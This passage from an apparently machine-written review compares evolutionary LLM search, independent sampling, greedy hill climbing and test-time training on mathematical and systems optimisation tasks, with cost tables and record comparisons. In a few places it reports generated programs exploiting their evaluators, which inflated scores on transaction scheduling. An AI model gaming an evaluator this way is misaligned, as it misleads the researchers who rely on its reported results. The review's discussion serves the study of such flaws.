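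*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) extended greedy search to somewhat larger budgets, using models of 20 to 32 billion parameters and up to 512 candidates per round. On circle packing, the search slightly exceeded the published record after 14 rounds, or about 7,200 calls, in less than five hours on eight GPUs. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, it beat AlphaEvolve's bound after 70 rounds, or about 36,000 calls.

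Their best score on sums and differences of sets, by contrast, appeared in round 2 and did not improve over thousands of further calls. It was 1.1095, well short of AlphaEvolve's 1.1584, and the other search methods they tried had the same top score. Programs did much better with 20 seconds to run instead of 5, a kind of gain that is not measured in studies that count only model calls.

Larger searches with open models can also produce new results. In *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on 21 scientific problems, combining parallel exploration, repeated refinement and local selection. They report substantial gains from scaling the search, including new constructions for the Erdős minimum overlap problem.

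The closest comparison with frontier models comes from agents, which work more freely than an evolutionary harness allows. They choose their own experiments, keep notes and files, and submit answers for scoring when they wish. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation and other fields. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score after time t closely followed

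S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the fitted ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β controls how steeply the score rises. At long times, the gap to the ceiling shrinks roughly as t^(−β). This is the same kind of slowdown as in the formula by Xing and colleagues when c is zero, except that the ceiling is estimated from the data instead of set at 1.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour averages to within one point for all five models. The same type of curve fitted runs of up to 72 hours, though those runs covered only 18 tasks and two models. Scores on single tasks were much less predictable, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs.

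Evolutionary methods may slow down in a similar way. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared AdaEvolve and GEPA, a method that evolves prompts, with an ordinary coding agent. Both methods kept improving with more compute, but their early advantage over the agent shrank.

In *EdgeBench*, a frontier agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did better in one long run than in several short ones. On 17 tasks, it averaged 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, compared with 36.1 for the best of six two-hour attempts. With small models, by contrast, Xing and colleagues found that dividing the budget among several runs usually helped. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent with notes and a long memory can abandon a bad approach without losing what it has learned, whereas a greedy search keeps editing its best program even when it is a dead end.

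## Does evolution beat independent sampling at equal cost?

Evolutionary search usually beats independent sampling when both get the same number of candidates. But each evolutionary candidate takes more compute because its prompt includes earlier programs, so a fair test gives independent sampling enough extra candidates to make up the difference. With that correction, evolution leads by a few percent or less in most published comparisons and by a wide margin in a few.

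### What one candidate costs

Oved and colleagues logged token use in 600 runs with GPT-5-mini, with the same three strategies, five tasks and run length as their forty-run experiments. For each task, they also drew 8,000 independent samples from a prompt containing only the task description.

Generating one evolved candidate took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the strategy and the task, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for one independent sample. On average, the tokens used for one evolved candidate could have produced 5.7 independent samples. Later candidates used more tokens than early ones because the prompts grew. Retries and planning calls also added tokens, with 1.3 to 1.8 model calls per candidate.

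The strategies also differ in how many tokens they use per candidate. AdaEvolve averaged 34,000 and OpenEvolve 23,000. On one task, one strategy used 1.9 times as many tokens as another for the same number of candidates.

Token counts probably overstate how much more evolution costs than independent sampling. Most of the extra tokens are in the prompt, and providers usually charge much less for prompt tokens than for output tokens. Suppose an evolved candidate uses 20,000 prompt tokens and 3,000 output tokens, while an independent sample uses 2,000 and 3,000. The evolved candidate uses 4.6 times as many tokens, but if an output token costs eight times as much as a prompt token, the candidate costs 1.7 times as much. Discounts for cached prompts would narrow the gap further.

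The harness can also spread a prompt's tokens over several candidates. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ask the model for up to seven different programs in one call. With the same hypothetical numbers, five separate calls use 115,000 tokens, while one call that returns five programs uses 35,000, or 7,000 per candidate. That is not much more than an independent sample uses.

### The equal-token comparison

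To compare the methods with equal token budgets, Oved and colleagues divided each budget among k evolutionary runs and took the best score those runs had reached when the tokens ran out. They used the k with the best expected result, which slightly favors evolution because a user wouldn't know that k in advance. The largest budgets were 28 to 48 million tokens, the amount the independent samples used.

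The table gives the range across the three strategies. The scheduling and Cloudcast figures exclude programs that exploited the evaluator.

| Task | Independent samples for the price of one evolved candidate | Evolution's lead, equal candidates | Evolution's lead, equal tokens | Sampling's gain from its last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% | 1.4% |
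| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% | 3.6% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% | 0.0% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% | 0.4% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

At equal tokens, evolution led independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 cases and fell slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on Heilbronn triangles, it led by 23% to 28%.

Measuring cost in tokens instead of candidates seems to matter less than Oved and colleagues imply when they write that the margin in favor of evolution "is often an accounting artifact". In their results, the average lead was 9% at equal candidates and 7% at equal tokens. Most of the leads were small to begin with, and the number of cases with a lead of 5% or less only rose from 11 to 12. Removing an exploit made a much bigger difference. AdaEvolve scored five times as high as independent sampling on transaction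 scheduling before the correction, and 2% higher after it.

The Cloudcast results are also uncertain, with 95% intervals for the three strategies running from 3% behind to 19% ahead.

Independent sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks by the end, while evolution was still improving after using about a fifth of its logged candidates. Oved and colleagues therefore describe their margins as lower bounds. That description seems right for larger budgets on Heilbronn triangles. If each doubling of samples raised the best score by another 1.4%, independent sampling would need about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples, to make up a 23% deficit. The description is less clearly right for Cloudcast, because sampling was still gaining 3.6% per doubling.

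A lead of a few percent can separate a near-record result from one far below the record. In circle packing, EvoX got very close to the record of 2.636. Its 4% lead over independent sampling means the best of 8,000 samples scored about 2.54, far below even the pre-AlphaEvolve record of 2.634. If we count records instead of average scores, evolution won this comparison easily.

### The same test with other models

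Oved and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows evolution's lead at equal tokens.

| Task | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
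| PRISM | 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

Haiku's results look much like GPT-5-mini's, but Gemini's don't. On the three systems tasks, evolution's average lead at equal cost was 30% with Gemini and about 2% with GPT-5-mini. Comparing at equal cost rather than equal candidates doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini's average lead was 31% at equal candidates. Gemini's lead may be larger because its independent attempts were weaker, which left more for later edits to improve. Evolution helped on Cloudcast with Gemini, though the GPT-5-mini data alone would reasonably have suggested otherwise.

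### Twenty dollars per problem

Gideoni and colleagues instead compared methods on a dollar budget, spending $20 on each of nine problems from AlphaEvolve's list. ShinkaEvolve used a mix of Gemini 2.5 models, and two simple baselines used only the strongest of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One baseline was independent sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, produces programs in generations of 20. After the first generation, each prompt includes three programs and their scores, picked at random from the programs in the previous generation that ran successfully. The prompts therefore show the model earlier work, but the harness doesn't select for high scores. After ten generations, the method starts again from scratch.

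The second autocorrelation inequality in the table is a relative of the first in which higher values are better.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
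| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Max-min distance (squared) | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve got the same result on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling beat it on four and lost on three. The experiment is therefore better evidence that simple feedback can replace an elaborate harness than that feedback is unnecessary. Even the 5–2 split is weak evidence that ShinkaEvolve is better than independent sampling, because two equally good methods would produce a split at least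 that uneven 45% of the time.

The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck could have changed several rows of the table. In a separate test on circle packing, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in only one of three runs when the prompt contained minimal domain knowledge, like the prompts used for the table, but in all three runs with its default prompt, which includes expert hints. The same hints lowered the two baselines' scores to 2.626 and 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints address mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make.

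The pattern was similar in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours per competition. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in six of ten cases. Independent sampling did so in only two, although both baselines could repeatedly debug their programs. However, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, with 50 candidates per problem, which leaves a strategy little time to recover from a bad start.

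Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets. ThetaEvolve's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because a larger program database only started to help after about 20,000 candidates.

### Always editing the best program

Hill Sampling, the greedy search by Beck and colleagues, uses no islands, archive or training. Each round produces 64 or 512 edited versions of the best program so far. A new version replaces the best program if it scores at least as well, which lets the search move between equally good programs.

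The comparison method, repeated sampling, edits the original program every time. Beck and colleagues gave both methods the same number of model responses: 12,800 for circle packing, 38,400 for sums and differences of sets, and 5,120 for Erdős minimum overlap. They didn't match tokens, but each prompt contains one program in both methods, so token use should be fairly similar unless the evolved programs grow much longer.

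Some of the best scores in the table come from separate runs with more time or more rounds. The last column describes the matched comparison, which used three runs per method.

| Task and model | Hill Sampling's best | AlphaEvolve | Compared with repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing, gpt-oss-20b | 2.635983 | 2.635863 | Hill Sampling clearly better |
| Sums and differences of sets, OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | No significant difference; same top score |
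| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better), Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.380898 | 0.380924 | Repeated sampling good on average, but no run as good as Hill Sampling's best |

The circle-packing result beats ThetaEvolve's score under strict overlap rules by less than a hundred-millionth.

On sums and differences of sets, the result was poor partly because the starting program searched only among integers below 250, whereas the best known sets contain widely spaced integers that can run into the millions. Beck and colleagues ran the search again with a different model, no starting program, more time for each candidate and a hint that good sets are sparse. This run reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score.

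In experiments by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve also both finished at 1.1095. Those searches used different models from Hill Sampling, so searches seem to commonly get stuck at this score. Independent sampling from a description of the problem got past it, reaching 1.1237, which suggests that building on earlier programs can hurt results on this task.

Beck and colleagues also tried adding many of the usual components to Hill Sampling, such as several parents, random or diverse older programs, separate subpopulations and the output of past executions. None gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. But they ran these tests on Erdős minimum overlap, which they chose because it needed the fewest rounds. A task where results improve quickly is a poor test of components meant to help searches that get stuck. Heilbronn triangles or max-min distance would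 have been more informative, because greedy runs often get stuck on them.

### Which tasks reward feedback?

Larger searches show more clearly how much the task matters. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) mainly studies test-time training, but it also compares OpenEvolve with independent sampling, without training either. Both methods used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 25,600 samples per problem. The denoising task is to remove measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells.

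| Task | Better | OpenEvolve | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380965 | 0.380906 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50719 | 1.51004 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9449 | 0.9344 |
| Denoising, first dataset | Higher | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Denoising, second dataset | Higher | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Independent sampling beat OpenEvolve on the Erdős minimum overlap problem, and also beat AlphaEvolve's result of 0.380924. OpenEvolve won on the other problems, even though its prompts grew so long that the context limit cut off many responses.

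The largest gap was in writing a fast GPU kernel, a program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. With the model's weights fixed, the best kernel took 5,352 microseconds when every attempt started from scratch and 2,061 when the search could build on earlier kernels. Training the model without letting it build on earlier kernels barely helped, reducing the best time from 5,352 to 5,274. The best human entry took 1,371, and only searches that combined training with reuse of earlier kernels beat it.

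The kernel task resembles the toy example in which a program needs several ingredients and each one raises the score. A fast kernel merges many small operations to reduce memory traffic, uses lower precision where it can, and passes the heavy multiplication to an existing library. A single attempt is unlikely to get all three right, but each one makes the kernel measurably faster.

On Erdős minimum overlap, the model only has to write a good numerical optimiser, which has up to ten minutes to improve a step function. A capable model can write such a program in one attempt, so evolution has less to add. The same is probably true of circle packing with the right model and prompt. Independent sampling reached 2.632 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the $20 comparison, and even with the small Qwen3-8B it nearly matched greedy search after 512 samples.

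Feedback can also help when independent samples are too alike. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (2026) compared search with feedback to independent sampling under four conditions, three with different written research advice and one with none. Each condition had ten pairs of runs, with seven model calls per run. Feedback gave a clear gain only when the advice was to use mutation and restarts, where it raised the mean score from 0.146 to 0.349 and helped in all ten pairs. Without feedback, 69 of the 70 programs written under that advice behaved identically during the search. Feedback used 1.44 times the input tokens and 1.57 times the reasoning tokens, but no more output tokens. Because extra independent samples added almost nothing, a 50% larger budget for them would hardly have changed the result.

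These differences between tasks help explain why earlier studies found larger gains from evolution. Another reason is that studies have used different prompts for independent sampling. The prompt for FunSearch's version without evolution contained a bare function that returned zero, the one for repeated sampling in the Hill Sampling experiments contained a full starting program, and the one in the $20 comparison contained a proper description of the problem. A better prompt makes independent sampling a stronger baseline without changing the evolutionary method.

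The choice between counting candidates and counting tokens should matter less for models that reason at length. In their cost estimates, Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average of 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 generated tokens per attempt. Adding 20,000 tokens of earlier programs to each prompt would roughly double the token count, but would raise the price by only about 15% if generated tokens cost eight times as much as prompt tokens. A comparison with equal numbers of candidates would then be close to one with equal spending.

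## Does a stronger model raise the yield more than extra samples?

Novikov and colleagues write that FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, whereas AlphaEvolve does better as its models improve. The two claims seem to conflict, and both are based on small experiments.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch with two models on the admissible set I(15, 10). Codey found the full set in two of five runs. StarCoder, which has 15 billion parameters, didn't find it in any of its five runs, although its best sets still beat the old bound. They concluded that FunSearch is robust to the choice of model, as long as the model can write code well enough. Five runs per model are too few to show whether Codey was better. Google hasn't published Codey's size, so the test is also hard to interpret as a comparison of model sizes.

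The AlphaEvolve paper tests model strength on only one task, the search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Its ablations on kissing numbers don't vary the model. Replacing the usual mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro with a single small model made the results significantly worse, averaged over three runs. This change reduced variety as well as strength, since the mixture is partly meant to produce diverse programs. The paper plots scores against a fraction of the compute budget, so readers can't tell how many extra samples the small model would have needed to match the mixture.

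Both claims could be right, because FunSearch's sparse prompts make little use of a stronger model's knowledge. AlphaEvolve gives its models a description of the problem and lets them edit any part of a long file. One successful program from the matrix search had a new optimiser, different starting values, extra terms in the loss function and new ranges of settings to try. When Novikov and colleagues let the models edit only the loss function, or removed the background material from the prompt, the results got worse.

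### Model size and the number of calls

Xing and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of several sizes in controlled experiments on splitting a budget between depth and breadth. They report that larger models lead when every model gets the same number of calls, with some exceptions. For example, with 512 calls on circle packing, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.999 and the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.980.

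A call to a larger model also uses more compute. When Xing and colleagues plotted scores against effective FLOPs, most of the larger models' lead disappeared. On max-min distance, the curves for the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters nearly coincided. On circle packing, the curves for the two largest models nearly coincided until they approached the ceiling. For a fixed amount of compute, many calls to a small model should therefore reach about the same score as fewer calls to a large one.

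However, this test can't detect small differences. The 14-billion-parameter model uses 1.75 times as much compute per token as the 8-billion-parameter one, less than one doubling of the budget. With ten runs per setting, it would be hard to tell whether the two models were equally good per call or equally good per FLOP.

The finding also applies only to models that can do the task reasonably well. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 0.615 on circle packing with 128 calls, and feedback didn't significantly improve its results on either task it attempted. Feedback raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on max-min distance from 0.694 to 0.906, but didn't significantly improve its results on circle packing.

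A model's size doesn't reliably predict whether it is good enough. With 512 calls on Heilbronn triangles, Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.253, while Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, reached 0.672. Part of the difference may come from reasoning, because Xing and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

In ThetaEvolve's experiments, extra samples did not make up for a model that was too weak. Wang and colleagues ran the same search with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, without training either. On the third autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better, the smaller model averaged 1.677 after 307,200 candidates, while the larger model averaged 1.550 after 33,280. If both wrote equally long answers, the larger model used 58% as much computation. It also did much better on circle packing, with the same two candidate counts.

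On the autocorrelation problem, tripling the small model's candidates from 102,400 to 307,200 improved its average by only 0.0065. If every further tripling helped as much, the small model would need about 20 more to catch up with the larger one, or roughly two billion times as many candidates. Extra samples helped much more on another task, which asks for a 29 × 29 matrix of 1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant. There, tripling the candidates raised the small model's average from 0.326 to 0.492, not far below the larger model's 0.550.

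The near-equality per FLOP probably doesn't hold between model families either, since developers keep getting better answers from the same amount of computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token. By the effective-FLOPs formula, it uses less compute per token than Qwen3-8B, which uses all of its parameters. Yet it did better on all three mathematical problems that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried with both models. Beck and colleagues likewise improved their Erdős minimum overlap bound from 0.380898 to 0.380882 by switching from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to gpt-oss-20b, which uses fewer than 4 billion parameters per token.

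### When is the cheap model a better buy?

Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with a strong one inside AlphaEvolve. The strong model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the strong one on the first autocorrelation inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost about a tenth as much overall. On harder problems, it tended to need an even larger multiple of the strong model's calls, and on Nikodym sets it never found the most elaborate constructions.

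The comparison changes if evaluation is expensive, because all the extra candidates from the cheap model have to be evaluated. Suppose a call costs 1 cent with the cheap model and 20 cents with the strong one, and the cheap model needs twice as many calls to get the same result. If evaluation is free, the cheap model costs a tenth as much. If each evaluation costs 18 cents, the totals are equal, since 2 × (1 + 18) = 20 + 18, and above that price the strong model is cheaper. If the cheap model needs five times as many calls, the break-even point is just under 4 cents per evaluation. If evaluating each candidate takes 100 compute-hours, the price of the model hardly matters.

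Georgiev and colleagues also found that using only the strongest models could be worse than mixing in some cheaper ones. They suggest that weaker models generally produce worse ideas but different ones, and that the added variety helps the search. Most of this section's comparisons use a single model at a time, so they may not measure this benefit.

Factors other than model choice also mattered. AlphaEvolve's bound on the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, rose from 0.8962 in the original white paper to 0.9610 in the 67-problem study, even though Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the same Gemini 2.0 models for both results.

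### More reasoning per candidate

One model can also use a token budget for many quick attempts or for fewer attempts with more reasoning. When success is rare, a search's chance of success is roughly the number of candidates times each candidate's chance of success. Using five times as many tokens per candidate therefore makes the search more likely to succeed if it makes each candidate more than five times as likely to succeed.

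In the earlier toy example, a good program needs three ingredients, each with a 1-in-100 chance. If better reasoning doubles each chance, a single attempt becomes eight times as likely to get all three, while a greedy search, which adds one ingredient at a time, becomes only twice as fast. By this logic, when a good program needs several ingredients, better reasoning or a stronger model should help independent sampling more than it helps evolution, and so reduce the need for an evolutionary loop.

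Direct evidence is limited. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) found that, with a fixed token budget, deeper reasoning on each candidate beat generating more candidates. Oved and colleagues point out that this result covers only one task and that both sides of the comparison used evolution.

In Oved and colleagues' logs, reasoning made up 5% to 24% of the tokens for each evolved candidate with GPT-5-mini, and about a third to two thirds with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The logs record no reasoning tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5, yet evolution's lead over independent sampling was about the same with Haiku as with GPT-5-mini on the two tasks tested with both models. These models differ in many other ways, so the logs can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

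Some recent systems let the model experiment before it submits a candidate. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), persistent agents design and run their own experiments, and they submit only 90 candidates in a whole run. The number of candidates is a particularly poor measure of effort for such systems.

### Training the model during the search

Test-time training is meant to make the model better at the one problem it is working on. In ThetaEvolve, a reinforcement-learning step after each round of 512 candidates adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round uses the adjusted model. EvoTune, an earlier system by Šurina and colleagues (2025), also alternates evolutionary search with reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the benefits of such training at AlphaEvolve's scale still needed investigation.

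The table gives ThetaEvolve's average scores over three runs, with and without training. For each model and task, both versions generated the same number of candidates.

| Task | Better | 1.5B, no training | 1.5B, trained | 8B, no training | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.027 | 2.350 | 2.6354 | 2.6360 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.683 | 1.641 | 1.550 | 1.521 |
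| Largest determinant | Higher | 0.326 | 0.481 | 0.550 | 0.570 |

Training helped in every case, but using the larger model helped more. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model beat the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model on all three tasks, with fewer candidates.

A candidate used for training takes about four times as much compute as one that is only generated, since by the usual approximation generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes another 6. On circle packing, the small model's 102,400 training candidates would then take about as much compute as 410,000 candidates generated without training. Training still looks worthwhile there, because 307,200 candidates without training averaged only 2.10. The result on the determinant task is less clear. With three times as many candidates, the untrained small model had a slightly higher average than the trained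 one, 0.492 against 0.481, though its best run was worse.

Wang and colleagues checked that the model was learning something useful about improving programs. When rewarded only for correctly formatted edits, it did no better on the autocorrelation problem than without training. A model trained on circle packing also did better than the original model on other tasks, without further training. But training a model that always started from the initial program worked worse than ordinary search without training, apparently because the model needs good intermediate programs to learn from.

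TTT-Discover, the system that Yuksekgonul and colleagues built, changes what the training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one exceptional program. TTT-Discover therefore weights each candidate by

w = exp(βR) / average of exp(βR),

where R is the candidate's score, the average is over candidates from the same parent, and β controls how strongly training favors the best ones. Suppose that 60 of 64 candidates score 0.90, three score 0.95 and one scores 1.00. Ordinary training would reinforce the three good programs more, in total, than the single best one. With β = 50, TTT-Discover would reinforce the best one almost six times as much as the other three combined. The system adjusts β automatically, because a value that is too high early on makes training unstable, while one that is too low later gives almost no signal.

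TTT-Discover also favors parents that have led to at least one excellent program, even if most of their offspring are poor. Each run costs about $500 and generates 25,600 candidates, in 50 steps of 512. All the results below used the same number of candidates.

| Problem | Better | gpt-oss-120b, independent sampling | gpt-oss-120b, OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b, TTT-Discover | Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover |
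|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 | 0.380932 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 | 1.50525 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 | 0.9472 |

Qwen3-8B with TTT-Discover beat the larger gpt-oss-120b with OpenEvolve on all three problems, so a better method mattered more here than a better model. That may be because both models can write a competent optimiser, whereas ThetaEvolve's smallest model often couldn't. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because TTT-Discover also chooses parents differently and OpenEvolve's long prompts caused many truncated answers.

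On the first autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover's longer process improved on independent sampling. Its early programs used gradient-based optimisation and lowered the bound to about 1.510, which is also where independent sampling ended. The model then switched mainly to linear programming, which lowered the bound to about 1.504. It reached the final record by concentrating on the constraints closest to binding.

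The GPU-kernel task gives a cleaner measure of the effect of training. Among searches that reused earlier kernels, training cut the best time from 2,061 microseconds to a record 1,161. In a second kernel competition, however, TTT-Discover didn't significantly beat the best human entry. On the denoising task, its headline score of 0.71 was about the same as OpenEvolve's without training.

The money could instead pay for a newer model. *AgenticEvolve* lists three small models from late 2026, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.47 to $0.60 per million output tokens. If each attempt were the length Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume, 25,600 attempts with one of them would cost about $200 to $260, roughly half the price of a TTT-Discover run.

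### When training raises only the average

Beck and colleagues also tested evolution strategies, another way of updating the weights. In each round, they made 64 copies of the model and added a little random noise to each copy's weights. They scored programs from each copy, then moved the original weights toward the copies that did well. In circle packing, this raised the average score but not the best one. The method found its best program when they set the learning rate to zero, so that the copies were still random but the model never learned. Repeated sampling from the unaltered model did better than that, though not as well as Hill Sampling.

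Training can raise the average score but lower the best one if it makes the programs more alike. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 12,800 candidates should be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. If training raises the mean by half a standard deviation but shrinks the standard deviation by a fifth, the expected best falls to about 3.6 of the original standard deviations above the original mean.

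This finding is weaker evidence against ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover because they train differently. They adjust the model based on which programs it wrote, whereas evolution strategies adjust it based on how 64 random changes to billions of weights affected the score. Beck and colleagues also tried rewarding each copy for its best program instead of its average, but that didn't help either. Their strongest evidence against the need for training may be that they reached a bound of 0.380882 on the Erdős problem using gpt-oss-20b without training. That is about 87% of TTT-Discover's improvement over AlphaEvolve, with a much smaller model.

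Smaller experiments suggest that the right amount of training depends on the task. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that one or two training steps were best on its code-generation tasks, and that further steps made the model worse. The paper, which used only 320 attempts, suggests that training saturates quickly on tasks where most attempts get an informative score. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) tried to keep the model's outputs varied during training. On the Erdős problem, this more than doubled its measure of diversity but slightly worsened the best score. Each run made 384 attempts and took about 32 hours on one GPU.

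### A stronger model without an evolutionary loop

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The yield was therefore about 9%, without a harness to select programs and feed them back to the model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that three of the manuscripts had a sign error.

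The release is strong evidence that a better model can make discoveries that no amount of sampling from FunSearch's models would have produced. Many of the results are proofs, which were outside FunSearch's scope. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). This check is an excellent test of a finished proof, but it usually gives a failed attempt no partial score for an evolutionary search to improve.

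The 9% is not directly comparable with AlphaEvolve's improvements on about 20% of its problems. AlphaEvolve's list was much shorter, mathematicians helped to choose it, and even a tiny improvement on a record counted as a success. OpenAI's count includes partial progress, which may be anything from a minor special case to most of a proof. The two lists may also differ greatly in difficulty.

The number of prompts doesn't measure compute either. After a single prompt, a model can reason for seconds or for many hours, and it may try and reject many approaches along the way. Some of the search that AlphaEvolve does between model calls may therefore happen inside one call. A fair comparison of the yields would require the total tokens or computation used on all 4,000 problems, including the failures.

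A yield from mostly single prompts also doesn't show how much more the same model would solve with repeated attempts. Brown's fitted curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on programming problems rises about twelvefold between one attempt and 10,000. OpenAI's model might gain far less if most of the remaining problems are beyond it, or far more if it often comes close to solving them.

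## What makes the gains stop?

A search can stop improving because the remaining steps are too hard for the model, because it has already found the best possible answer, or because better answers lie outside the space it searches. It can also get stuck with a poor kind of program, as many of the greedy runs on max-min distance did. Restarting can help a stuck run, but no number of samples can beat an optimal answer or reach one that the setup excludes. If the evaluator has a flaw or its scores are noisy, the best-so-far score can keep rising after real progress has stopped.

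### Records with little room left

Circle packing is probably at or very near its optimum, since the latest records agree to seven decimal places. Beck and colleagues found two newer claims on the web, one from Hyra, Tencent's AI research agent, and one from a system called Evölther. Neither packing passed their strict overlap check. After they shrank the circles slightly to remove the overlaps, Hyra's packing scored below ThetaEvolve's, while Evölther's beat Hill Sampling's by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. That margin is about three times the gap between adjacent double-precision numbers of this size, which is 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. At this level, whether a packing counts as valid can depend on the order in which the evaluator does its arithmetic.

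Such close agreement suggests an optimum but doesn't prove one. Proof requires a bound from the other side, a value that no answer can improve on. *A curated collection of optimization constants* (Damek Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026) lists the best bounds on both sides for dozens of problems. The table uses its figures from June 2026.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | Record in June 2026 | Proven limit | Largest possible further improvement |
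|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380868 | 0.379005 | 0.5% |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5098 | 1.502862 | 1.2802 | 15% |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1740744 | 1.3333 | 14% |

On Erdős minimum overlap, the old record was already so close to the proven limit that only tiny gains were possible. The searches of 2025 and 2026 still closed only 3% of that gap. On the other two problems, slow progress could mean that the searches are weak or that the proven limits are far from the true optimum.

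### Limits set by the formulation

In the $20 comparison, every method finished at 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, the same as AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues tested whether this apparent optimum was the true one by changing the formulation of the problem.

The task is to find an even function that, like its Fourier transform, becomes permanently non-negative as close to zero as possible. AlphaEvolve used a formulation from a 2017 mathematics paper, which considers only functions of the form

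f(x) = [α₀H₀(√(2π)x) + α₁H₄(√(2π)x) + α₂H₈(√(2π)x) + α₃H₁₂(√(2π)x)] · e^(−πx²),

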